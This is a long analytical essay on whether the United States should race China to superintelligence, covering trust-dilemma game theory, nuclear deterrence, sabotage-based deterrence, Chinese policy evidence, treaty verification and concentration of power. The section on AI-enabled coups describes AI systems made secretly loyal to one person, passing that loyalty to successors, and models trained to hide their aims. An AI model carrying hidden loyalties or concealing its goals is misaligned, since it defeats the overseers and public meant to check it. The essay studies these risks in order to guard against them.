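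Katzke and Futerman use payoffs that require far less trust. They argue that the worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less certain a state needs to be that its rival will hold back, so checks on compliance with an agreement could be far from perfect. They are right, but all of these numbers are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to pay attention only to the order of the payoffs. That order is the same in all three trust dilemmas, yet the trust needed ranges from 11% to 67%, so a government can't decide whether to hold back just from knowing that the contest is a trust dilemma.

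### What decides which game it is

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how the type of game depends on the size of the prize. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as war or uncontrolled AI.

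When the rival chooses the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the country pays c for it. The contest is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger, the game is a trust dilemma. Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of winning. Accelerating alone then gains 0.25 × 8, or 2. The countries can cooperate if they think the shared cost is above 2, but both will accelerate if they think it is lower.

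This exposes a gap in the Manhattan Trap's argument. A decisive advantage makes a race more dangerous, which raises c, but it also makes first place much more valuable than second, which raises A − B. Katzke and Futerman emphasise the danger and proponents of racing emphasise the value of winning, but assuming that ASI is decisive does not settle which is greater.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the returns from ordinary AI matter more, and countries can sustain restraint if it brings higher returns in the meantime than a mutual race. Each can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. That threat is much weaker if AGI may arrive in the next round, because there may be no later round in which to punish anyone. Aschenbrenner's short timeline therefore makes cooperation harder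 as long as the prize exceeds the shared harm. In every version, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, so each needs a way to check what the other is doing.

The RAND model's result may depend on simplifications such as treating the danger as the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second racer added enough risk, a country might do better to hold back even if its rival was racing.

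### States that want more than survival

Katzke and Futerman assume defensive realism, the view in international relations that states mainly seek security and do not pursue power for its own sake. Proponents of racing usually also appeal to security. But some governments may want dominance. In the illustrative trust dilemma, such a government might value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. It would then race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. If both governments had these preferences, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. The Trump administration has stated an aim of "global AI dominance," so this worry is not only theoretical. An ambitious government would still have to survive the race, but it would accept more danger to win.

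A government may also accept more danger than its citizens would. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that considers its own subjugation as bad as human extinction will build ASI, because 10% is less than 20%.

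Most people would probably rather live under a foreign power than die. Suppose that China's project would have the same 10% chance of going out of control, and that loss of control means extinction. American restraint would then carry a 2% risk of extinction and an 18% risk of Chinese dominance. For a citizen who thinks dominance would be half as bad as extinction, restraint is as bad as an 11% risk of extinction, so racing, at 10%, is still slightly better. If the citizen thinks dominance would be a quarter as bad, the figure for restraint falls to 6.5%, and racing is clearly worse. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10%, restraint would be the better choice even for the government.

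### If superintelligence is not decisive

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND collection that also includes Kreps's argument for speed. He points out that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If the United States can't safely invade North Korea now, an AI-driven economic boom would not obviously enable it to invade China. It would need either a first strike that destroyed practically every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence.

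A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all of them would be only 13%. Even with a 99.9% chance against each weapon, there would be an 18% chance that at least one survived. These figures are invented, and real failures would not be independent, but the example shows how reliable such an attack would have to be. The defender could also build decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

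Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon suggests that a state facing such a shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop, apparently in part because of American work on missile defence.

Fearon concedes that his countermeasures would fail against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But he thinks that if we assume AI could have any power the laws of physics permit, racing would still make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that humans can judge whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that asking this might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon's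 case is strong against an AI that is somewhat better than the best human engineers, but it becomes less certain the further AI goes beyond them.

Even if a very large lead would be decisive, a small one might not be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Theft and copying would make it hard to keep rivals that far behind, and catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier. Armies also need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build. An intelligence explosion could open a wide gap quickly, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and no state would have the advantage if control were lost.

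RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise rejects the idea of a sprint to AGI and calls the competition a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete to put AI to use. If that is right, a country that reaches AGI a year late loses time and money but can recover. A lead could still matter a great deal. Fearon accepts, for example, that better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That possibility justifies protecting those forces and investing in AI, but not accepting a high risk of catastrophe to finish first.

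A government can't know in advance whether superintelligence will be decisive. If it thinks this unlikely, it will see little to gain from racing and little reason for its rival to attack. The worst case is that its rival disagrees, because racing could then provoke a war over an advantage that does not exist.

### Would a nuclear power start a preventive war?

States have gone to war because they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage in power. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless give reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over ASI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. An attack might not destroy the other side's AI programme. And it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. If these doubts are correct, Katzke and Futerman exaggerate the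 danger of war. They also assume well-informed governments, but real ones may be too slow or confused to attack at the right time.

But governments have run such risks before. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy put the chance of such a war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger, because China claims the island and a large share of the world's advanced chips are made there.

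Mistaken fears could be enough to provoke an attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, emphasises that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

A race could also make war more likely without anyone planning an attack, whether or not ASI would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had got into its systems. AI-enabled weapons would leave less time for decisions, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that calls between leaders might then come too late to stop an escalation.

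### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states could use the threat of attack to prevent a race. In 2025 they proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, no state would try to build ASI alone, because each would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage, perhaps by spoiling the training of a model, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

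The proposal starts from the same fear as the Manhattan Trap but uses it as a deterrent, so it faces the same doubt about whether a nuclear power would really attack. Rendall and colleagues cite *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) for the view that states would hesitate to go to war over a rival's AI research. A bluff might still deter a cautious government, but a government that saw through it would go ahead.

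MAIM also requires states to know when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, identifies a key assumption behind such schemes, which is that rivals can detect a level of AI progress at which stopping a project would prevent smarter-than-human AI. This assumption is easiest to satisfy if ASI requires one huge, conspicuous data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread across many sites to eventually make such data centres unnecessary, so they think MAIM could slow progress for a time but not stop it.

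Sabotage may also become harder as AI companies improve their defences. Even in wartime, states have carried out few cyberattacks with very large effects. If hacking and covert sabotage no longer worked, missiles would be the only option left, and a government that wrongly believed its rival was training an ASI might fire them at an ordinary data centre. Mueller argues that a victim also may not know who sabotaged its project, in which case it can't deter attacks by threatening retaliation.

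Mutual sabotage would not necessarily leave anyone better off either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once. In the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. On this view, the practical task is to make those threats less likely to end in war. This is a fair answer to critics who prefer a world without such threats, but not to those who doubt that states would carry them out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or an open race would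 carry the greater risk of nuclear war. They think MAIM's main appeal is that it might allow more time for safety research and diplomacy, provided that the threats did not make the two countries too hostile to negotiate.

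## Is China racing, and does race talk close off cooperation?

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in conversations about AI safety. According to this argument, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Many of the people who defend America's AI strategy to him on these grounds admit that they are not experts on China.

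The fourth premise of the race argument is that some other actor is already racing to AGI or is likely to start. These two claims need different evidence. Chinese budgets and policy documents can help show whether China is racing now, but they are much weaker evidence of what its leaders would do if they came to believe that a few months' lead could be decisive.

### China's plans and spending

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, argues in his 2026 book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this conclusion, add that some of these actors probably believe the narrative, while others may be inflating the threat.

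Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke gave much of the evidence in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, and its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The leaders wanted AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports, so the government's AI+ Initiative encourages industries to adopt the technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project and thought the race to AGI was between American companies.

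The journalist Yi-Ling Liu reached a similar conclusion in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" in its March 2026 Five-Year Plan. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which took decades to change economies.

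ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (April 2025) presents a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer points out that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for the development of AGI in 2023. The Skeptic replies that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that the party newspaper explained it in that sense a couple of months later. When the industry ministry then offered funding for "AGI", the projects it described included data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

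They also disagree about money. The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. This is a large sum, but it must also cover robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. The American Stargate project planned to spend $100 billion a year on computing power alone. Alibaba promised to invest about $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon spent in 2024.

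The Believer blames American export controls for the lack of giant Chinese clusters, but by one estimate China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, and spread them over many small sites that often stood partly idle. This is the Skeptic's best point, because a government determined to reach AGI first would probably have concentrated those chips. Regulators also made Baidu wait months for a licence before it could release its chatbot to the public in 2023, a delay that would be odd if China were racing.

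ChinaTalk found the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. It also objected to treating China as a single actor, since some AI company founders dream of AGI while officials want practical results.

### Signs of a change

Those founders have become more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was AGI. By September he was calling AGI only the starting point and superintelligence the goal. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Chinese lab leaders now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, one of the leading labs, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in ASI, although Wu's speech suggests that at least one of them does.

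The state also supports some work on AGI. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou find that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring an alternative to scaling up language models, in which an AI system learns by interacting with real surroundings. An American analyst who looked only for enormous data centres might miss this work. But it does not look like a rush to AGI, and many American researchers would expect this route to take longer than scaling up language models.

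ChinaTalk suggested that a race might be starting if the government or major investors radically centralised resources and changed their public tone. By late 2026 the tone had changed. In November the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China scholar Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view.

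The evidence on resources is weaker. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, notes that the new Five-Year Plan centralises control over where companies build data centres, but he thinks the purpose is to make AI cheap enough for China to give away its models and spread them worldwide. Choosing where data centres go is also very different from pooling their chips for one project, and Liu found no concerted effort to pool them.

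The *Qiushi* article could support either side. If China's leaders take an intelligence explosion seriously, they have a better reason to negotiate with the United States, but they may also conclude that they must not lose the race. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would race once its leaders understood the stakes, so China's behavior before then can't refute his prediction.

Chinese leaders' private intentions are hard to read. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has promised that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition", but he would have reason to say so even if it were false, because alarming Washington could bring tighter export controls. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. It also quotes the opposite view, that a race "needs at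 least two competitors trying to win".

Spending and construction are better evidence than speeches because they are harder to fake. They show that China is competing hard in AI and that some of its companies want AGI, but they show no state crash programme. China is therefore probably not racing in the sense that the fourth premise requires. It is much less clear whether China is likely to start, and that may depend on what the United States does.

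### How a declared race could become a real one

Critics of race talk worry that it could create the race it describes. This could happen in four steps:

1. American leaders declare that they are racing China to a technology that will let the winner dominate.
2. Chinese leaders infer that the United States means to dominate them. They can't be sure whether this is a plan or just rhetoric, and it is safer to assume the worst.
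3. They respond with an effort of their own. They pool chips, increase secrecy and drop rules that would slow their companies down.
4. American officials see this effort and conclude that China was racing all along, so they speed up too.

By the end, the belief that started the process has become true. A later observer could not tell whether China had always intended to race or had only responded to the United States. In a trust dilemma, each round of this cycle also makes each government less confident that the other would hold back.

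Something similar has happened with the roles reversed. In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Liu traces American fears of losing an AI race to that document. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, Beijing's priorities at the time were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. American technology and defence circles nevertheless saw the plan as the start of a historic contest. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, although general progress in AI would explain some of that increase.

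To show that American race talk is having this effect on China, critics would need to establish that Chinese spending rose after American declarations, went to AGI in particular, and had no better explanation, such as the success of ChatGPT or of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Internal documents or testimony that gave the American race to AGI as the reason would be stronger evidence.

The Commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project in November 2024 offers a rough test of whether such proposals provoke China to race. ChinaTalk found no Chinese crash programme less than five months later, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found none after ten months. The Five-Year Plan was still cautious after sixteen months. If the recommendation alarmed Beijing, it did not produce a visible matching programme. But the Commission only advises Congress, so Chinese leaders may reasonably have waited to see whether anyone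 would act on its advice.

There is more direct evidence that race talk harms the debate within China. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American analyst, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, and a Chinese participant at one meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, passed on by Sacks to Liu, but it suggests that race talk can weaken the people in China whom American safety researchers would want to succeed.

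Export controls probably matter more than anything American officials say, because they do China real harm. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a speaker in China who thinks the controls caused "a coalescence of effort" among Chinese chip companies and helped them advance quickly. That is plausible, but China already wanted to make its own chips, since it set up its first big chip fund in 2014, eight years before the Biden administration's main controls. It could also want them for ordinary economic and military reasons.

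The controls may even have made a Chinese race to AGI less likely so far. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on scaling up computing power. The controls may therefore have strengthened China's motive to race while reducing its ability to do so. That motive will remain even if Chinese chips catch up and the controls no longer hold China back.

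Proponents of racing often argue that China would race whatever the United States did, so there is nothing to lose by provoking it, as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes their position. China's record is evidence against this, because its government had years to start a crash programme and apparently did not. But the same record also weakens the critics' claim that race talk provokes China. American politicians and executives have talked about an AI race since at least 2018, and if talk alone were enough to provoke China, it should probably have had more effect by now. An actual American crash programme would be a far stronger provocation, and nobody has seen how China would respond to one.

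### Official talks and the scientists' dialogues

Race talk has not stopped the US and Chinese governments from discussing AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration returned to the subject in 2026. US and Chinese teams discussed AI in September alongside trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Later that week, during Xi's state visit, the two countries agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments'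 announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen nine days later. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said the next day that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

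The administration that promised global dominance in AI also negotiated with China about its dangers, so the strongest version of the critics' claim, that racing and talking exclude each other, is false. But nothing the two governments have announced would limit what either can build. A channel for incidents is useful after something has gone wrong, and a racing country gives up almost nothing by agreeing to one. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Race thinking may therefore leave room for talks while keeping limits on AI development off the agenda.

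American policy has blocked some cooperation more directly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. China had launched its own counterpart in February 2025 and offered to cooperate on preventing serious risks. Rendall and colleagues think bringing Chinese experts into the existing forums would be an important first step.

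Scientists have been able to cooperate more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together senior researchers from China and the West. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, they called for research into ways to verify safety claims across borders, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they urged countries to agree on red lines that others could check.

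The dialogues show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on specific dangers, including loss of control. But their agreements aren't binding, and companies have kept moving towards the red lines the experts agreed on. A fully self-training model like the one Zhipu wants would come close to crossing the red line on self-improvement, and American labs are automating more of their own research.

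### What a restraint agreement would have to verify

An agreement not to build ASI would work only if each side could check that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman start from research on why arms control is so rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but the country will refuse them if they reveal so much that they expose military secrets. This balance is hardest to get right when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, and when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces.

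AI in general has both of these problems, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They think an ASI project is different. It would need the largest data centres, full of chips that inspectors can recognise, so it should stand out from most civilian AI. ASI also does not exist yet, so no country's economy depends on it. Governments could protect their military secrets by keeping the sites that train frontier models separate from the computers that run AI for their armed forces.

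Satellites could find the construction without anyone's permission. Katzke and Futerman would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips themselves, so that a cheat who got past one method might still fail against another. They do not expect to catch every violation, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose that a government is 50% sure its rival is complying, and that its checks would catch a secret project 80% of the time. If the checks find nothing, it should become about 83% sure:

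0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

In the illustrative trust dilemma above, where restraint is the better choice only if the rival is more than 67% likely to hold back, these imperfect checks would turn a decision to race into a decision to hold back. But a government that began only 20% sure that its rival would hold back would reach about 56% after the checks, and should still race. The two countries would therefore need some trust before the inspections began, and hostile rhetoric reduces that trust.

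Katzke and Futerman may overestimate how easily an ASI project would stand out. The companies most likely to build ASI also sell general-purpose AI to the public, and each new model they train could be a step towards it. A satellite can show that a company has built a large data centre, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to learn how much computing power each training run used, or what the resulting model could do. Companies guard such details closely, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show.

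Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would also get harder if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary. An agreement based on monitoring data centres might therefore last for years, but probably not forever.

Rendall and colleagues mention several proposals for international control. Those that would restrict ASI or pause frontier development include *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, and *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. Any plan to govern an intelligence explosion needs a way to tell when one is starting, which is difficult if the evidence is inside private labs. Other proposals would create an international agency to regulate ASI or put all advanced research into a single international project.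 Rendall and colleagues consider joint safety research more achievable, and think it might succeed even if everything else failed.

### The breakout objection

Aschenbrenner thinks any such agreement would collapse because "breakout" is too easy. A country could sign, wait for its rival to relax, then sprint through an intelligence explosion to a decisive advantage. Even a country that did not want to cheat would fear that the other might, so it would have to sprint first.

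He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The superpowers each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained dominance by secretly building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. He believes restraint on superintelligence would resemble the world with no nuclear weapons.

Katzke and Futerman reply that in a trust dilemma a government has no reason to break out unless it thinks its rival is doing so. They also don't think a treaty would need a threat of airstrikes against rogue data centres, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed, because awareness of the danger of war might be enough to make countries comply. This answers Aschenbrenner only if leaders see the dangers of racing as clearly as Katzke and Futerman do. A leader who was confident of controlling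 ASI and of finishing before anyone could attack would still be tempted to break out.

The objection also depends on how long a sprint would take. If a country needed a year to get from the permitted level of AI to ASI, and its rivals needed four months to notice and three to respond, the rivals would have five months to spare. If the sprint took only six months, they would be a month too late. A treaty therefore has to stop development well short of the dangerous level, and it may have to limit the stock of chips as well as their use, since a country that already had the chips could sprint much faster. An agreement signed once AI was doing most AI research might leave too little time for any inspection to help.

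Breaking out would also be less tempting if rivals could soon catch up, as an article in Lawfare and a commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggest. But an honest winner would then also gain less from the race.

Aschenbrenner's own plan would also require verification. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, challenges proponents of racing to say what the winner would do next, since a rival a year or two behind would soon have AGI too. Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer to share the benefits, but the United States would then have to check that China had given up its own superintelligence projects, as it would under a treaty signed today. After winning the race, the United States would be much better able to detect and punish cheating, but China would have to accept inspections from a country that no longer had anything to fear from it.

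## Would a national AGI project concentrate power?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a successful American project to build superintelligence would threaten the liberal democracy that its supporters want to defend. If the United States won the race, it might have nothing to fear from other countries, but the people who controlled the system might also have little to fear from their fellow Americans.

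### How an advantage abroad becomes one at home

Proponents of racing already accept that an AI could be powerful enough to defeat the Chinese army. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an AI could also overpower anyone in the United States who resisted the people in charge of it. Those people might be the president, the head of the project or a few security officials. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would be far more likely to succeed, and that democracy would depend on how decent and competent this small group was.

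AI could also replace the people who can now limit rulers' power by refusing to cooperate. Aschenbrenner's fear of robotic armies under foreign dictators applies equally to an American president. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines did the work of soldiers, civil servants and ordinary employees, mutinies, resignations and strikes would lose most of their effect. A plotter would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

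Forethought describes three ways for a small group to gain this kind of power. The most open is to make AI systems obey one person. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and in a crisis the armed forces might deploy them before anyone had decided what the robots should do if an order was illegal. Second, the head of an AI project could have its AI workers build a system that was secretly loyal to him, and that system could pass its loyalty on to its successors until some of them controlled weapons. Third, a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or find loopholes in the constitution.

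Solving alignment would not remove these dangers, since an AI that faithfully did what one person wanted would be ideal for a coup.

All of this is a forecast about AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out. By then, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. More capable AI could hide a loyalty better but also improve the tools for detecting it, and nobody knows which effect will be stronger. A single national project would make detection harder, because no rival would have both the skill to examine the project's systems and a reason to expose what it found there.

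### What secrecy and haste do to oversight

Courts, legislatures and journalists can't restrain a project they know little about. Katzke and Futerman expect a country in a race to build ASI quickly, in secret and without public input.

An ASI would need principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Its builders would have to decide what those principles are, and what the system should do if, for example, the president and the Supreme Court disagree about what is legal. Forethought points out that a system cautious enough to prevent every coup might also be less useful for ordinary work, which gives its builders a reason to make it more obedient. Congress and the public could argue about these questions for years in an open process, but a few engineers and officials would probably settle them in a secret crash programme.

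Secrecy could also hide how far ahead the project was. In 2025, AI developers had no duty to tell the public what their internal models could do. If AI took over the research, fewer employees would be there to notice and report wrongdoing. A small group might then have much stronger AI than anyone in Congress realised.

Katzke and Futerman also suspect that ASI may be incompatible with democracy however carefully people build it. Republics have survived by keeping power within limits, and it is hard to imagine effective limits on a power this large. The best result might be an "enlightened despotism". If they are right, their argument applies to anyone building ASI, including private companies, and not just to a national project.

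### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Forethought wants developers to prohibit their AI systems from helping with coups, both in the documents that set out how a model should behave and in their contracts with governments. It recommends that independent experts check models for secret loyalties, and that companies have security strong enough to stop their own executives from tampering with the models. It also wants developers to share their best systems with several independent groups. It says governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup.

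A single national project would need more than this. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests limiting such a project to the initial training and safety testing of models. It would then have to share models almost as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could also bar it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media.

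But a president could abolish these rules. Competing companies have to offer good products to survive, whereas a monopoly would share its AI only if a policy required it to. Forethought had seen no plan that came close to solving this. In its later coup report, Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that removing some would require other people's agreement, and that leaders might never think of seizing power without an easy opportunity. This is plausible, but the safeguards would have to be in place before AI could help anyone take power, and a race leaves less time to design them.

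### Companies, a national project or an international one

The main options are to leave AGI to several private companies, put it under one state-led project, or create an international project. The table compares them and shows which option each consideration favors.

| | Several companies | State-led project | International project | Points towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals | Several in the West, plus China | None in the West, but China may speed up | Fewest, if China joins | International project, if China joins |
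| Oversight | Regulators, courts and competitors, though companies can hide internal models | Congress and the courts, though secrecy weakens both | Member governments watch one another, but voters have less influence | International project, slightly |
| Security against theft | Weaker now, though the state could require more | Strongest defences, but the most tempting target | More governments and staff have access | State-led project, slightly |
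| Difficulty of seizing control | Hard, unless one company pulls far ahead | Easiest to seize | Hard, unless the host country takes over | Several companies or an international project |

A national project would end the race between American companies. Forethought doubts that this would improve safety much, because regulation could restrain the companies instead, and because rivals examine each other's systems and compete to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear, because pooling all Western chips might lengthen the American lead or prompt China to pool its own.

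A single project would have the government's best security and fewer systems to protect from theft, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Forethought concludes that centralisation would probably keep AI away from terrorists and minor states but might not stop China from stealing it, since China is the most skilled attacker and would have even more reason to try.

Concentration of power seems to be the strongest objection to centralising AGI development. One project would hold more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and it would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the White House than several companies could, if only because a president has limited time. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" for this reason, though it calls its analysis rough and is very uncertain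 about the result.

That judgement depends on how likely an AI takeover is, so people who agree about a national project's effects can still disagree about whether to have one. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose that a single project would cut the risk of a takeover by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 5% should oppose the project, because it would reduce that risk by only one point. Someone who puts it at 50% should support the project, because the reduction would be ten points.

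Aschenbrenner believes a government project is coming anyway, which would make the comparison matter less. Forethought doubts that centralisation is inevitable, because rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could split the revenue and both still profit. The government could also protect national security through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies. If one company pulled far ahead, regulators could make it sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one.

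An international project would spread control among several governments. In the Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a network of non-profit labs in different countries under multilateral governance. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the idea at more length, though the group describes most of the series as work in progress. On a Forethought podcast, the group's researcher Rose Hadshar discusses a model based on Intelsat, the international consortium that ran the first global network of communications satellites. The model would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, not as a weapon, and its voting rules might make a US-led coalition workable.

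She also discusses whether the first developer of AGI could become, in effect, a world government. An international project would not remove that danger, because it could become a monopoly too, controlled by more governments but still without a competitor. If most of its computers were in the United States, an American president could seize them, and the other members might be unable to do anything about it. Bengio's network of labs would reduce this risk, but it would give thieves more targets.

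### The case for government control

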